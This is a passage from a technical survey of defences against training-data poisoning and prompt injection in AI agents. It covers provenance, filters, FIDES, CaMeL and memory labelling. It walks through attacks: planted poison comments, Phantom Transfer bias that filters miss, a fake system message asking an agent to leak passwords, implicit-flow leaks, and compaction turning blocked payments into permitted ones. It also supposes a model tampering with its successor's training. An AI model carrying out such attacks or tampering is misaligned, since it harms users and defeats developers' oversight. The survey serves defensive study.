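Defining "valid" is the harder part. A workable definition is that every document in the dataset has a recorded source, matches its recorded hash and has passed through the approved version of each step. Software can check all of this. A developer would prefer a stronger definition, that training on the dataset gives no outsider any control over the model, but nobody can check that for the first version of the dataset, so Clark and Wilson's induction argument would have no base case. Clark and Wilson made a similar compromise with essays, recording who wrote them because there was no way to check the content.

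### One web page on its way to the model

Suppose an attacker plants a comment on a news article, and a crawler saves the article with its readers' comments. The early steps below follow the Dolma 3 corpus pipeline, which Graf and colleagues simulated.

The crawler stores the page with its address, the time and a hash. This entry begins the log that C4 requires. The page is still unconstrained data, so no rule applies to its content yet. But the log is weak evidence for anyone outside the company. Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, point out that a secure web connection does not sign the data it carries, so the developer often cannot prove what a site served. Sites could start signing their pages, or the developer could use special hardware or cryptography to make a provable record of an ordinary connection. Either method would identify the site but not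 the author of the comment.

Next, a program reduces the page to plain text. A certifier can examine this program under C2, which is worthwhile because extraction can block an entire route of attack. Graf and colleagues found that automatically placed adverts never reach the corpus because the text the scraper captures doesn't include their content. Comments usually do get through, and the extracted text may no longer mark where the article ends and the comments begin. A later step would need that boundary to label them separately.

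The pages with planted comments then went through the filters. A set of fixed rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of them, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a learned quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. The classifier does not satisfy C5. One of the language checks, which requires at least two common English words, satisfies C5 in a narrow sense, because it correctly determines whether any input contains them.

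Deduplication made no difference to the planted comments. A certifier can verify that a program removes identical documents, but an attacker can vary the wording.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Nobody can certify the rewriting model under C2, so this step reduces some kinds of poison without a guarantee.

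The dataset becomes constrained data when somebody approves it. From then on, rule E1 allows only listed programs to change it. A company breaks this rule if any engineer with access to the storage can edit a file. To prevent this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval from several people for any change, and regular rehashing.

When training begins, the system should hash the data again and compare the result with the approved list. This is the integrity verification procedure that C1 covers. It can be slow enough that developers skip it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds with ordinary tools, and current models are far larger. Its system hashes data on the graphics processor as the data arrives, up to 180 times faster for datasets and 269 times faster for models. Checking data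 on arrival also closes the gap between check and use that early versions of LOMAC left open.

Training is the last transformation procedure. To satisfy C2 fully, a certifier would have to show that training turns a valid dataset into valid weights, and nobody knows how to show that in the sense of "valid" that matters. The attacker's comment has now influenced the model, even though all the comment's records are in order.

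### How signed records work

Someone who can edit the dataset may also be able to edit the list of hashes. Signed provenance makes such changes detectable.

Admitting data begins with hashing it. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. For a large dataset, a program builds a Merkle tree by hashing each block of data, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash remains. If one block changes in a dataset of a billion blocks, the program has to recompute only about 30 hashes to update the tree.

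The person or service approving the dataset then signs the final hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attestation is a signed statement about how a file came to exist. It might list the hashes of the input files, the program that ran and the hash of the output. A transparency log stores attestations in an append-only record that outsiders can inspect, so a signer cannot quietly replace an old statement with a new one. Clark-Wilson rule C4 also requires an append-only log.

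In-toto is a framework for checking a series of attestations. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that the owner of a pipeline specifies who should carry out each step and in what order, and whoever receives the result can check the signed attestations against that plan. The plan is similar to a set of Clark-Wilson access triples, but Clark-Wilson's rule E2 stops an unauthorised step from running, while in-toto reveals it when somebody checks the result.

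SLSA, an industry specification for software supply chains, grades how well a producer protects the process of building software. At the first build level, there must be a record of how the package was built. The second level requires a signed record from a hosted build service, and the third requires the service to be hardened against attack. Unlike Biba's integrity levels, SLSA's levels grade the build process, and a package's level does not depend on the levels of the packages it uses. A dataset of anonymous web text could therefore come from a level-3 process even though Biba's low-water mark rule would give the dataset the lowest integrity level.

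Atlas applies these techniques to the whole lifecycle of a model. A program running alongside the pipeline hashes each step's inputs and outputs. The step runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it is running. Each signed record also contains the hashes of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a deployed model back to its data. Spoczynski and colleagues measured a training overhead of less than 8%, but only when fine-tuning small models. They also note that graphics processors, where most training happens, still have limited support for attestation.

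*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed list of ingredients that links a model's weights to its datasets, code and settings. It does not yet have a procedure for withdrawing the attestations for a dataset found to be poisoned and for everything built from it. Signing very large datasets also takes a lot of computation, so the paper suggests hashing only a sample of the blocks. That is risky when a few documents are enough for an attack. If all the poison is in one block, a sample of 1% of the blocks has a 99% chance of missing it.

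### What a signature is evidence of

A valid signature on a dataset is evidence that the holder of a particular key approved these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. This is enough to detect some real attacks. If the compiler of a list of web addresses records a hash of each page, a later user can tell when a new owner of an address has replaced the content. Signatures can also reveal when an insider has swapped a dataset or model after approval. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

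A signature does not show that the content is harmless. Safronov and colleagues list the detection of data poisoning among TAIBOM's uses, but the method checks whether a dataset still matches its hash, so it misses any poison that was present when the dataset was signed. They warn that "trusted", in their sense, does not mean secure. SLSA similarly offers no protection against a producer who deliberately makes malicious software.

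### Proving that the approved training happened

An attestation still requires trust in whoever signed it, or in the hardware. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of that trust with a cryptographic proof. The developer first publishes a Merkle-tree hash of the dataset, which fixes its content without revealing it. After training, the developer publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the released model came from a named public model, through a declared training program, using only that dataset. A reader can check the proof without seeing the private data. The proof also covers how the program chose its batches, so a dishonest developer cannot secretly train on some examples more than the declared program allows.

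For Clark-Wilson, the proof settles whether the certified procedure ran on the approved data and nothing else. Producing it takes a lot of computing. Each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so proving 1,000 steps one after another would take roughly five to nine hours. Checking the finished proof takes less than a fifth of a second. The method works only for LoRA and similar add-ons. It also doesn't remove poison from the public starting model or the committed dataset, and the proof is still valid when either is poisoned.

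### Can a learned filter satisfy C5?

If records cannot show that data is harmless, a filter has to. Suppose a filter gives each document *d* a score *f*(*d*) and admits it if the score is at least *t*. To satisfy C5, a certifier would have to establish that

for every possible document *d*, if *f*(*d*) ≥ *t*, then *d* is harmless.

A certifier has no short definition of "harmless" text to work from, as it would for a valid entry on a delivery form. A learned filter gets its behaviour from examples, and an attacker can write text unlike any of them. Harm can also depend on how documents combine. In the bird-naming experiment by Clarke and colleagues, clean examples made the poisoned ones more effective, so a filter that judges each document alone could not predict the result.

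So a learned filter fails C5. It can still reduce the amount of poison, and Banerjee and Aarne estimate how much that would help. They start from the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which at an average of 1,150 tokens each come to about 287,000 tokens. They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in all. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, one token in a thousand gets through, and the attacker has to plant

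287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens.

This is only 0.00029% of the corpus. With a filter that catches 99%, about 29 million tokens would be enough.

The attack is harder than the percentage suggests. The 287 million tokens amount to 250,000 documents. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, about 4% of planted comments survived both text extraction and filtering, so an attacker would have to plant comments on about 6.3 million pages for that many documents to reach this extra filter. A filter that really caught 99.9% would be a serious obstacle.

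The estimate also rests on several assumptions:

- The number of documents needed stays the same in a model nearly 400 times larger than the largest one tested.
- The attacker wants a simple backdoor, like the ones tested.
- The filter catches the same share of poison whatever the attacker writes. An attacker who learns how it works could do much better, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret.
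- The filter never removes clean text. If it wrongly removed 1%, it would discard about a trillion clean tokens, or roughly 3,500 for each poisoned one. Reviewers could not hope to sort through them.

### Poison that filters miss

In experiments, filters have fallen far short of 99.9% against carefully made poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones meant to extract private data from a fine-tuned model. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples. The best filter missed most of them and scored 0.378 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

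Draganov and colleagues set up their Phantom Transfer experiments to help the filters. For example, they told a teacher model to love the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every answer that contained a related word or in which another model detected any favourable feeling. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "A software intermediary" in reply to a question asking what an API is. Models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the United Kingdom.

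The researchers told one of the filters, a language model, exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers, depending on the target, and the simpler filters flagged clean answers at similar rates. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers to questions about its favourite things, compared with 50% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. When another model paraphrased every answer, the rate at which GPT-4.1 mini named the target fell from 78% to 24% for Ronald Reagan but rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. Similar filters caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the failure was not simply due to bad filters.

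These results come from fine-tuning, mostly on datasets that were entirely poisoned. Since the attack depends on the poisoned share of the data, a small amount in a large corpus might have little effect. Draganov and colleagues also did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

Provenance records could help here where filters failed. The teacher's bias came from its instructions, which nobody could recover from its answers. An attestation that included those instructions would have revealed the attack. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, and it would be sensible to record the full prompt too. The record is useful only if the attacker does not control the system that makes it.

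### Who may approve a dataset

Clark and Wilson's rule E4 bars the people who certify a procedure from running it. In a training pipeline, the engineer who writes a filter should not also approve it or run it on the final dataset. Otherwise one person could add a source, weaken the filter that would have rejected it and sign the result. SLSA describes a similar case in ordinary software that a second reviewer might have stopped, in which a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap added code to redirect funds to themselves.

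Banerjee and Aarne apply this to the filters as well as the data. They want several people to authorise each change to a filter, and a tamper-proof log to record those changes. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filter still catches them. They propose dividing the filters among separate teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline, though they admit that this slows work and may produce worse filters. They suspect that fine-tuning data gets less scrutiny than web text because developers expect attacks from the web and underestimate the threat from their own staff.

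A second approver can check sources, program versions and totals, but not the text itself. In the 100-trillion-token corpus, where documents average 1,150 tokens, an approver who read 1,000 random documents would have about a three-in-a-million chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones. Separation of duty therefore protects much better against unauthorised changes to the pipeline than against poisoned documents that arrive through it.

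Executives pose a further difficulty because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. The Clark-Wilson workshop's database group was worried about this kind of uncertified override.

Official guidance recommends many of these controls, but following it is voluntary. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly advised organisations to track where their AI data came from, verify it with hashes and digital signatures, and keep an append-only record of changes. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for AI integrity that defines security levels and gives concrete guidance, as a framework from the research organisation RAND does for the theft of model weights. They want NIST to write voluntary frameworks for AI integrity.

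Laboratories have also said more about theft. When Anthropic introduced its stricter ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it said two people had to authorise access to model weights, mainly to stop outsiders from stealing them. The same control could protect a training dataset from tampering. Banerjee and Aarne think many such measures slow development enough to keep companies from adopting them.

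### When models prepare data for their successors

Developers increasingly use models to write training examples, score them and maintain the code that filters them. Suppose one copy of a model writes the examples, a second filters them and a third approves the dataset for training the next version. Each copy has its own account in the log, and every signature is valid. Whether or not the copies can count as separate approvers, they share any corruption in their weights.

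This arrangement undermines the induction argument because each model's integrity depends on its predecessor's, and every check relies on a model from the same line. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a hidden loyalty to its successors through the data it writes, and that a model with its own goals might tamper with its successor's training.

A developer can break the chain by keeping some steps out of the models' control. Ordinary software can enforce the list of approved sources and programs, and people can hold the keys that sign the final dataset. An unrelated model can do the filtering, although Phantom Transfer worked across model families and got past uncompromised filters. Staff can also plant test samples that the filtering model has never seen, and remove them before training. A disloyal model might recognise the test samples and handle only those correctly,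 so passing the test is weaker evidence about a model than about an ordinary program.

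## Limiting an agent's actions after it reads untrusted content

Labels on a conversation are useful only after somebody has endorsed the model's weights. Biba's low-water mark can then be applied to an agent's context, which is everything the model reads before producing its next output. The context starts out trusted because it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. Once the agent reads something untrusted, the whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call the model proposes after that. Consequential tools, such as those that send money or delete files, run only on trusted calls.

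*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes this rule directly from Biba. The rule stops injected instructions from reaching consequential tools, however persuasive they are, but it gives agents the same problem as the convoy planner. Most useful agents read email, web pages or other people's documents, and a single message from a stranger can leave an agent unable to act for the rest of the conversation. Much recent research therefore looks for ways to use untrusted content without making the agent's context untrusted.

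### Why the papers put trusted data at the bottom

Biba puts trusted data at the top and lets information flow down. Most papers on information-flow control turn this order upside down. They write *a* ⊑ *b* to mean that data labelled *a* may flow to a place labelled *b*. Trusted data may go anywhere, so it has the lowest label:

trusted ⊑ untrusted.

In the Biba model, a mixture gets the lower of its two inputs' levels. The papers instead use the join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that both inputs may flow to. Both methods label a mixture of trusted and untrusted data as untrusted (trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted).

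The reversal makes it easier to track integrity and secrecy together. Secrecy labels already run from public at the bottom to secret at the top, so information flows upwards in both orders and one join operation can combine both kinds of label. The reversal can confuse readers who know Biba, because reading a stranger's email lowers the context's integrity level in Biba's model but raises its label in the papers. The rest of this section therefore calls data trusted or untrusted.

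Labels can also be lists of people, as in Myers and Liskov's decentralised labels. A secrecy label might list everyone who may read a piece of data. If a program mixes two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result.

### How FIDES keeps the context trusted

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines the low-water mark with ways to keep untrusted text out of the context.

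FIDES starts by labelling the data that tools return. A label can cover a whole result or a single field, so an email's timestamp might be trusted while its subject and body are not. If untrusted text enters the context, FIDES joins the text's label with the context's label, and every later output of the model gets the combined label.

To avoid the drop, FIDES compares each new result with the context before the main model, or planner, reads it. If the result is less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the content just before the call. The planner can therefore decide to forward a document it has never read, and FIDES labels the decision as trusted and the document as untrusted.

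When a task requires a model to read the untrusted text, the planner can send a question and a variable to a second model that has no tools, usually called the quarantined model. Its answer goes into a new untrusted variable. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern.

The planner sometimes needs the quarantined model's answer to decide what to do next. For example, if a user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar when an email requests one, the planner must know whether such an email exists. The planner can require a typed answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The software enforces the type by allowing the quarantined model to output only tokens that fit. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, which is too little for an instruction, so a policy might let the planner read it and still act. The label records the type,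 so the policy can accept an untrusted yes but reject an untrusted paragraph. Deciding when to accept such answers is a form of endorsement.

In the calendar example, the planner would read the "yes" answer, ask for the meeting's details to be stored in a second variable, and pass that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could still get a false meeting added to the calendar, but could not make the planner call a different tool.

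FIDES checks every tool call against a policy before running it. One rule allows a call to a consequential tool only if the call is trusted. Another lets a tool send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule limits what a successful injection can leak, but it does not stop the injection itself.

### Following the labels through one request

In the earlier example, an agent summarises project emails for a manager, and one email contains instructions to forward mail to an outside address. Suppose the policy requires a trusted decision to send and a trusted recipient but accepts any message body, and that the user's request gives the manager's address. The table compares FIDES with an agent that only tracks labels.

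| Step | Agent that only tracks labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The instructions and request arrive | Context: trusted | Context: trusted |
| 2. The model searches the mailbox | Call: trusted, so it runs; context: trusted | Call: trusted, so it runs; context: trusted |
| 3. The search returns untrusted emails | The text enters the context; context: untrusted | The emails go into variable A; A: untrusted; context: trusted |
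| 4. A model writes the summary | The main model writes it; summary and context: untrusted | The quarantined model writes it into variable B; B: untrusted; context: trusted |
| 5. The model tries to email the manager | Call: untrusted, so the software refuses it | Call and recipient: trusted; body: untrusted; the email goes out; context: trusted |

The agent that only tracks labels is safe but cannot do the job. If the malicious email had fooled it into writing to the outside address, the software would have blocked that call too.

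In FIDES, the planner never reads the malicious instructions. The quarantined model reads them and may follow them, but it has no email tool. The attacker can still make it write an empty or false summary. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the email's body to be trusted as well, but then the agent could never send a summary of untrusted emails. The summary remains untrusted after it arrives, so if the manager uses an agent, that agent should label the summary as untrusted.

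### How many tasks FIDES completes

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 goals for an attacker to pursue through injected text. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, with GPT-4o first and o1 second.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
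|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 / 70.0 | 37.0 / 48.0 | 59.0 / 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 / 82.0 | 73.0 / 75.0 | 41.0 / 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 / 96.2 | 37.5 / 37.5 | 52.5 / 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 / 87.6 | 20.0 / 17.1 | 47.6 / 54.3 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 / 84.0 | 41.9 / 44.4 | 50.0 / 60.8 |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES recovered about 8 percentage points of that loss with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, which handled variables better, but it still completed far fewer tasks than an agent without checks.

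Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable under these rules. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids if the file is untrusted. Other failures were planner errors, such as confusing two variable names. The travel tasks are an exception. Their policies let many tools run in an untrusted context, so an ordinary agent with checks lost little there, while FIDES with GPT-4o had trouble using the variables.

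The researchers counted no successful attacks with the checks on. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent using GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. Hiding untrusted text stopped most attacks even without the checks, but a planner that opened an untrusted variable was as vulnerable as any other model.

The perfect result depends partly on how the researchers set the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they could not miss a field that mattered, but a developer has no list of future attacks to work from. The count also leaves out attacks that only change the agent's text, such as making it recommend a particular hotel. The results don't test typed answers either, because the researchers turned that feature off, as most AgentDojo tasks don't need it.

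### The 2026 release and its defaults

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a plausible report that ends with a fake system message, with instructions to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment.

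The demonstration disables the feature that hides untrusted text, so the model reads the fake message and may obey it. The software lets the model read the password file, but doing so makes the context private as well as untrusted. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the post. If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file, the integrity rule would have blocked that, because the file-writing tool cannot be called from an untrusted context. A developer can also have the software ask a person to approve blocked calls.

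By default, the framework hides untrusted text, so the agent needs a second model call whenever it has to use that text. The framework also has a dry-run mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, which is the same as Biba's audit policy.

Developers will forget to label some tools, so the default label matters. According to Microsoft's release announcement, an unlabelled tool's output counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a web-search tool, any web page would then be able to control the agent. Microsoft's product documentation gives a safer default, untrusted and public, though an individual item without a label still counts as trusted. Elsewhere in the same documentation, an unlabelled tool's output takes the combined label of its inputs, so a web page would be trusted if the search query was.

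Given these contradictions, a developer should explicitly label every tool that fetches outside content. Tools that read confidential data, such as customer records, also need labels. Otherwise the default marks that data as "public", and the secrecy rule will not stop the agent from publishing it.

### Ignoring text that does not matter

FIDES hides text from the planner whether or not the next step depends on it. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses what to hide at each step, based on what that step depends on. Suppose an agent has read a list of payments in which a stranger's payment description contains an injected instruction, and the user then asks for something unrelated. A screener program estimates which parts of the conversation the next step depends on. The software joins the labels of those parts and masks everything less trusted or more secret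 than the joined label. If the screener doesn't select the payment description, the model never sees it and the context stays trusted.

The researchers tried two screeners. One uses another language model to identify which parts matter. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The neural network was right only 81% of the time in testing, but its mistakes do not let untrusted text through under a trusted label. If the screener wrongly leaves out an untrusted passage, the software masks it and the model may lack information it needs. If it wrongly includes one, the context becomes untrusted and consequential calls need the user's approval.

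On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policies and lost less than 2% of task completion under attack. These results are not directly comparable with those of FIDES, because RTBAS requires the user to confirm calls that break the policy. If an agent reads a recipe online and then tries to buy the ingredients, for example, the user has to decide whether to trust the page. Zhong and colleagues warn that people who get too many confirmation requests start approving them without thinking. RTBAS treats unlabelled text as trusted and public, the same default described in Microsoft's release announcement.

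### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the planner write a complete program before the agent reads any untrusted data. For the email request, the program might look like this:

```
emails = search_mailbox("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

The malicious email arrives while the first line is running, after all three lines have been written, so it can change the summary but cannot add a fourth line.

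A fixed plan can still pass bad data to a tool. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the plan has to take the account number from the invoice, which an attacker may have written. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and each tool's policy checks those records.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) separates the effects of these two defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. Writing the plan first is generally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47 combinations, the attack could succeed through calls already in the plan.

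The researchers also found a way to bypass the fixed plan. When the agent's task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the tool it specified. The program never changed, but whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions. Two attacks succeeded this way when CaMeL's policies were off.

CaMeL completes far fewer tasks with the policies on. Garby and colleagues ran it three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of the 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the number fell from 34 to 18.

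Zhou and colleagues found an even larger drop on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. Their own system, ELBA, has the model write programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject forbidden actions before a program runs. Unlike CaMeL's planner, an ELBA agent can call the model again after reading data. ELBA tracks trust with an existing Haskell library that applies the low-water mark. An agent can hand untrusted data to a subagent, so that only the subagent's context becomes untrusted. The subagent keeps its tools, but the library blocks consequential calls once the subagent has read the data.

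| Model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

The figures are tasks completed out of 21. With the policies on, ELBA completed 1.5 to 2 times as many tasks as CaMeL, which suggests that part of CaMeL's loss comes from planning everything in advance. But ELBA also lost almost half its tasks, so the policies account for much of the loss.

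ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL because it calls the model again whenever it needs a new program. CaMeL's planner writes its program once if there are no errors, though each question to the quarantined model still adds a call and more tokens.

### When untrusted data chooses the branch

So far, labels have followed data as programs copy and combine it, but data can also affect what a program does without being copied. Suppose a program contains the line "if the email mentions an overdue invoice, pay the supplier". The payment order and the supplier's account number both come from the trusted program, but the email's author decides whether the payment happens. This is an implicit flow, in which data influences which branch a program takes.

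A program can handle the simple case by giving everything inside a branch the label of the condition that selected it. CaMeL does this. Garby and colleagues show that it is not enough, using a secrecy example that goes back to the 1970s. In simplified form:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

The balance is secret. If it is large, the third line makes `tmp` false and secret. The fourth line's assignment doesn't run, so `rich` stays true and public. The last line depends only on that public value, so the software allows the email. If the balance is small, the third line's assignment doesn't run, the fourth makes `rich` false, and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is large, although the email contains no secret value. The software doesn't detect this leak because it cannot label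 a variable when the assignment to it never runs.

The same gap could let a stranger use an untrusted email to trigger a payment that looks trusted.

Costa and colleagues chose not to track implicit flows of secrets in FIDES because they judged that full tracking would in effect forbid an agent from using any tool with public effects once it had read something secret. Their guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data that a program copies or combines. An observer may still learn something about the secrets from the order in which the agent calls tools.

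### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues' alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small, mathematically defined programming language for agents. A program in it can send text to a model, run the code the model returns, or open a separate conversation and discard it afterwards. Every value and conversation has a label. The interpreter stops the program if a branch that depends on secret or untrusted data would change a conversation whose label is less restrictive than the data's. In the bank balance example, this rule would stop the program at the third line.

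The main theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that untrusted input has no effect on trusted results. Take two runs of the same program that differ only in untrusted input. Models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities that the first and second runs end in the trusted result *q*. They may add up to less than 1, because a run can also get stuck or never finish. The theorem states that there are numbers *ω*(*q*), adding up to at most 1, such that for every *q*

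*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*).

If both runs always finish, their probabilities must be identical. Otherwise, the differences between them, added up over all trusted results and halved, come to at most the average of the two runs' chances of not finishing:

½ Σ |*μ*(*q*) − *ν*(*q*)| ≤ ½ (*d*₁ + *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are those chances. If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the differences over all trusted results add up to at most 6 percentage points.

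The proof uses a third run that skips every step that depends on untrusted data and substitutes an empty value. The two original runs differ only in that data, so they both lead to the same third run. Skipping steps can only make a program more likely to finish, so the third run reaches each trusted result at least as often as either original. The third run's probabilities are the *ω*(*q*) in the theorem.

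The allowance for unfinished runs is necessary because stopping a program reveals something about the data that stopped it. A single stop reveals little, but repeated retries can reveal much more. In CaMeL, the code that retries failed programs is ordinary Python that does not track labels, and Garby and colleagues explain how an attacker could use those retries to extract a secret one bit at a time. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program on made-up data, so the errors it learns from contain nothing an attacker wrote.

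The researchers checked the theorem and the interpreter with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem makes no assumptions about the model's outputs. But it compares two inputs to the same model, so it doesn't cover a backdoor that responds to trusted text. It also requires correct labels, and its integrity guarantee no longer holds if a program endorses untrusted data.

Randori endorses some data, in steps that its planner writes before reading anything untrusted. On the banking tasks, it completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

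### Labels in stored memory

Many agents save information for later conversations. If an agent saves untrusted text without its integrity label, it can treat that text as trusted when it reads it again.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and gets a request to pay it on Tuesday. An attacker may have put malicious instructions or a false account number in the invoice. SPA stores the invoice with its label and shows Tuesday's planner only a short description of it. The planner writes a complete plan, and the software checks where every value would go before running anything. If the plan would use an untrusted account number for a payment, SPA rejects the plan. The planner gets only one try, so it cannot keep revising a bad plan until it passes.

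Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with tasks that span several requests. With the label checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded on the extended version and none on the original. But task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3% on the extended version and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original. The agent still found the stored item it needed in about 90% of cases, so memory worked reasonably well. Completion fell mainly because many legitimate tasks, including paying a genuine invoice, require an agent to act on outside information.

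Rather than block a memory completely, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, restrict how the agent may use it. They rank statements by how much they should control the agent's behaviour:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission.

Each stored statement has a kind, which is what it appears to be, and an authority, which is the strongest kind its source may establish. The agent may use it only up to

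level = min(kind, authority).

If a web page states that the user's company has approved a product, the agent may report the claim but may not order the product because of it. The statement looks like a permission, but a web page has only enough authority for a description. A model classifies each statement, such as by calling it a permission or a description, and can get this wrong. The mistake cannot raise the page's authority, because the software sets that from its record of how the text arrived. Only an explicit request from the user can raise a statement's authority.

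The researchers tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 1.9% |

One competing defence, TMA-NM, let through even fewer attacks than SAFE-Mem on three of the four models, but its agents could recall less than 10% of what users had asked them to remember, compared with 83% to 86% for SAFE-Mem's agents.

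Tools can lose labels too. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that can send private messages and another that returns sent messages with a public label. If the agent sends a private message to its own user and reads it back, the message is now labeled public. Untrusted text could come to be labeled trusted in the same way, so a tool that stores data needs to store the label with it.

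### Summaries that pass for the user's words

When a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once, the agent's software performs compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier messages and the agent continues from the summary. Under the low-water mark, a summary of a conversation that includes untrusted text is also untrusted.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., November 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message. FIDES trusts user messages by default, so if software using it added summaries this way, FIDES would treat any untrusted text in them as trusted.

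Fei and colleagues tested Progent, not FIDES. Progent is a defence that reads the user's request and generates a list of the actions the agent may take. They had it generate a new list for each request because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks when the list was fixed at the first request, compared with 68% when it was updated.

In one example, a user asks about March spending, and a transaction in the bank records contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. When the conversation gets too long and is summarized, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then treats the summary as the user's request and permits a transfer to the attacker's account.

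Plain data can have the same effect without containing any instruction. In another test, the user had told the agent which account to pay the rent into, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. After compaction, one version of Progent's list allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases and another in 59%. When the researchers gave Progent the user's own words instead of the summary, its list never allowed that payment.

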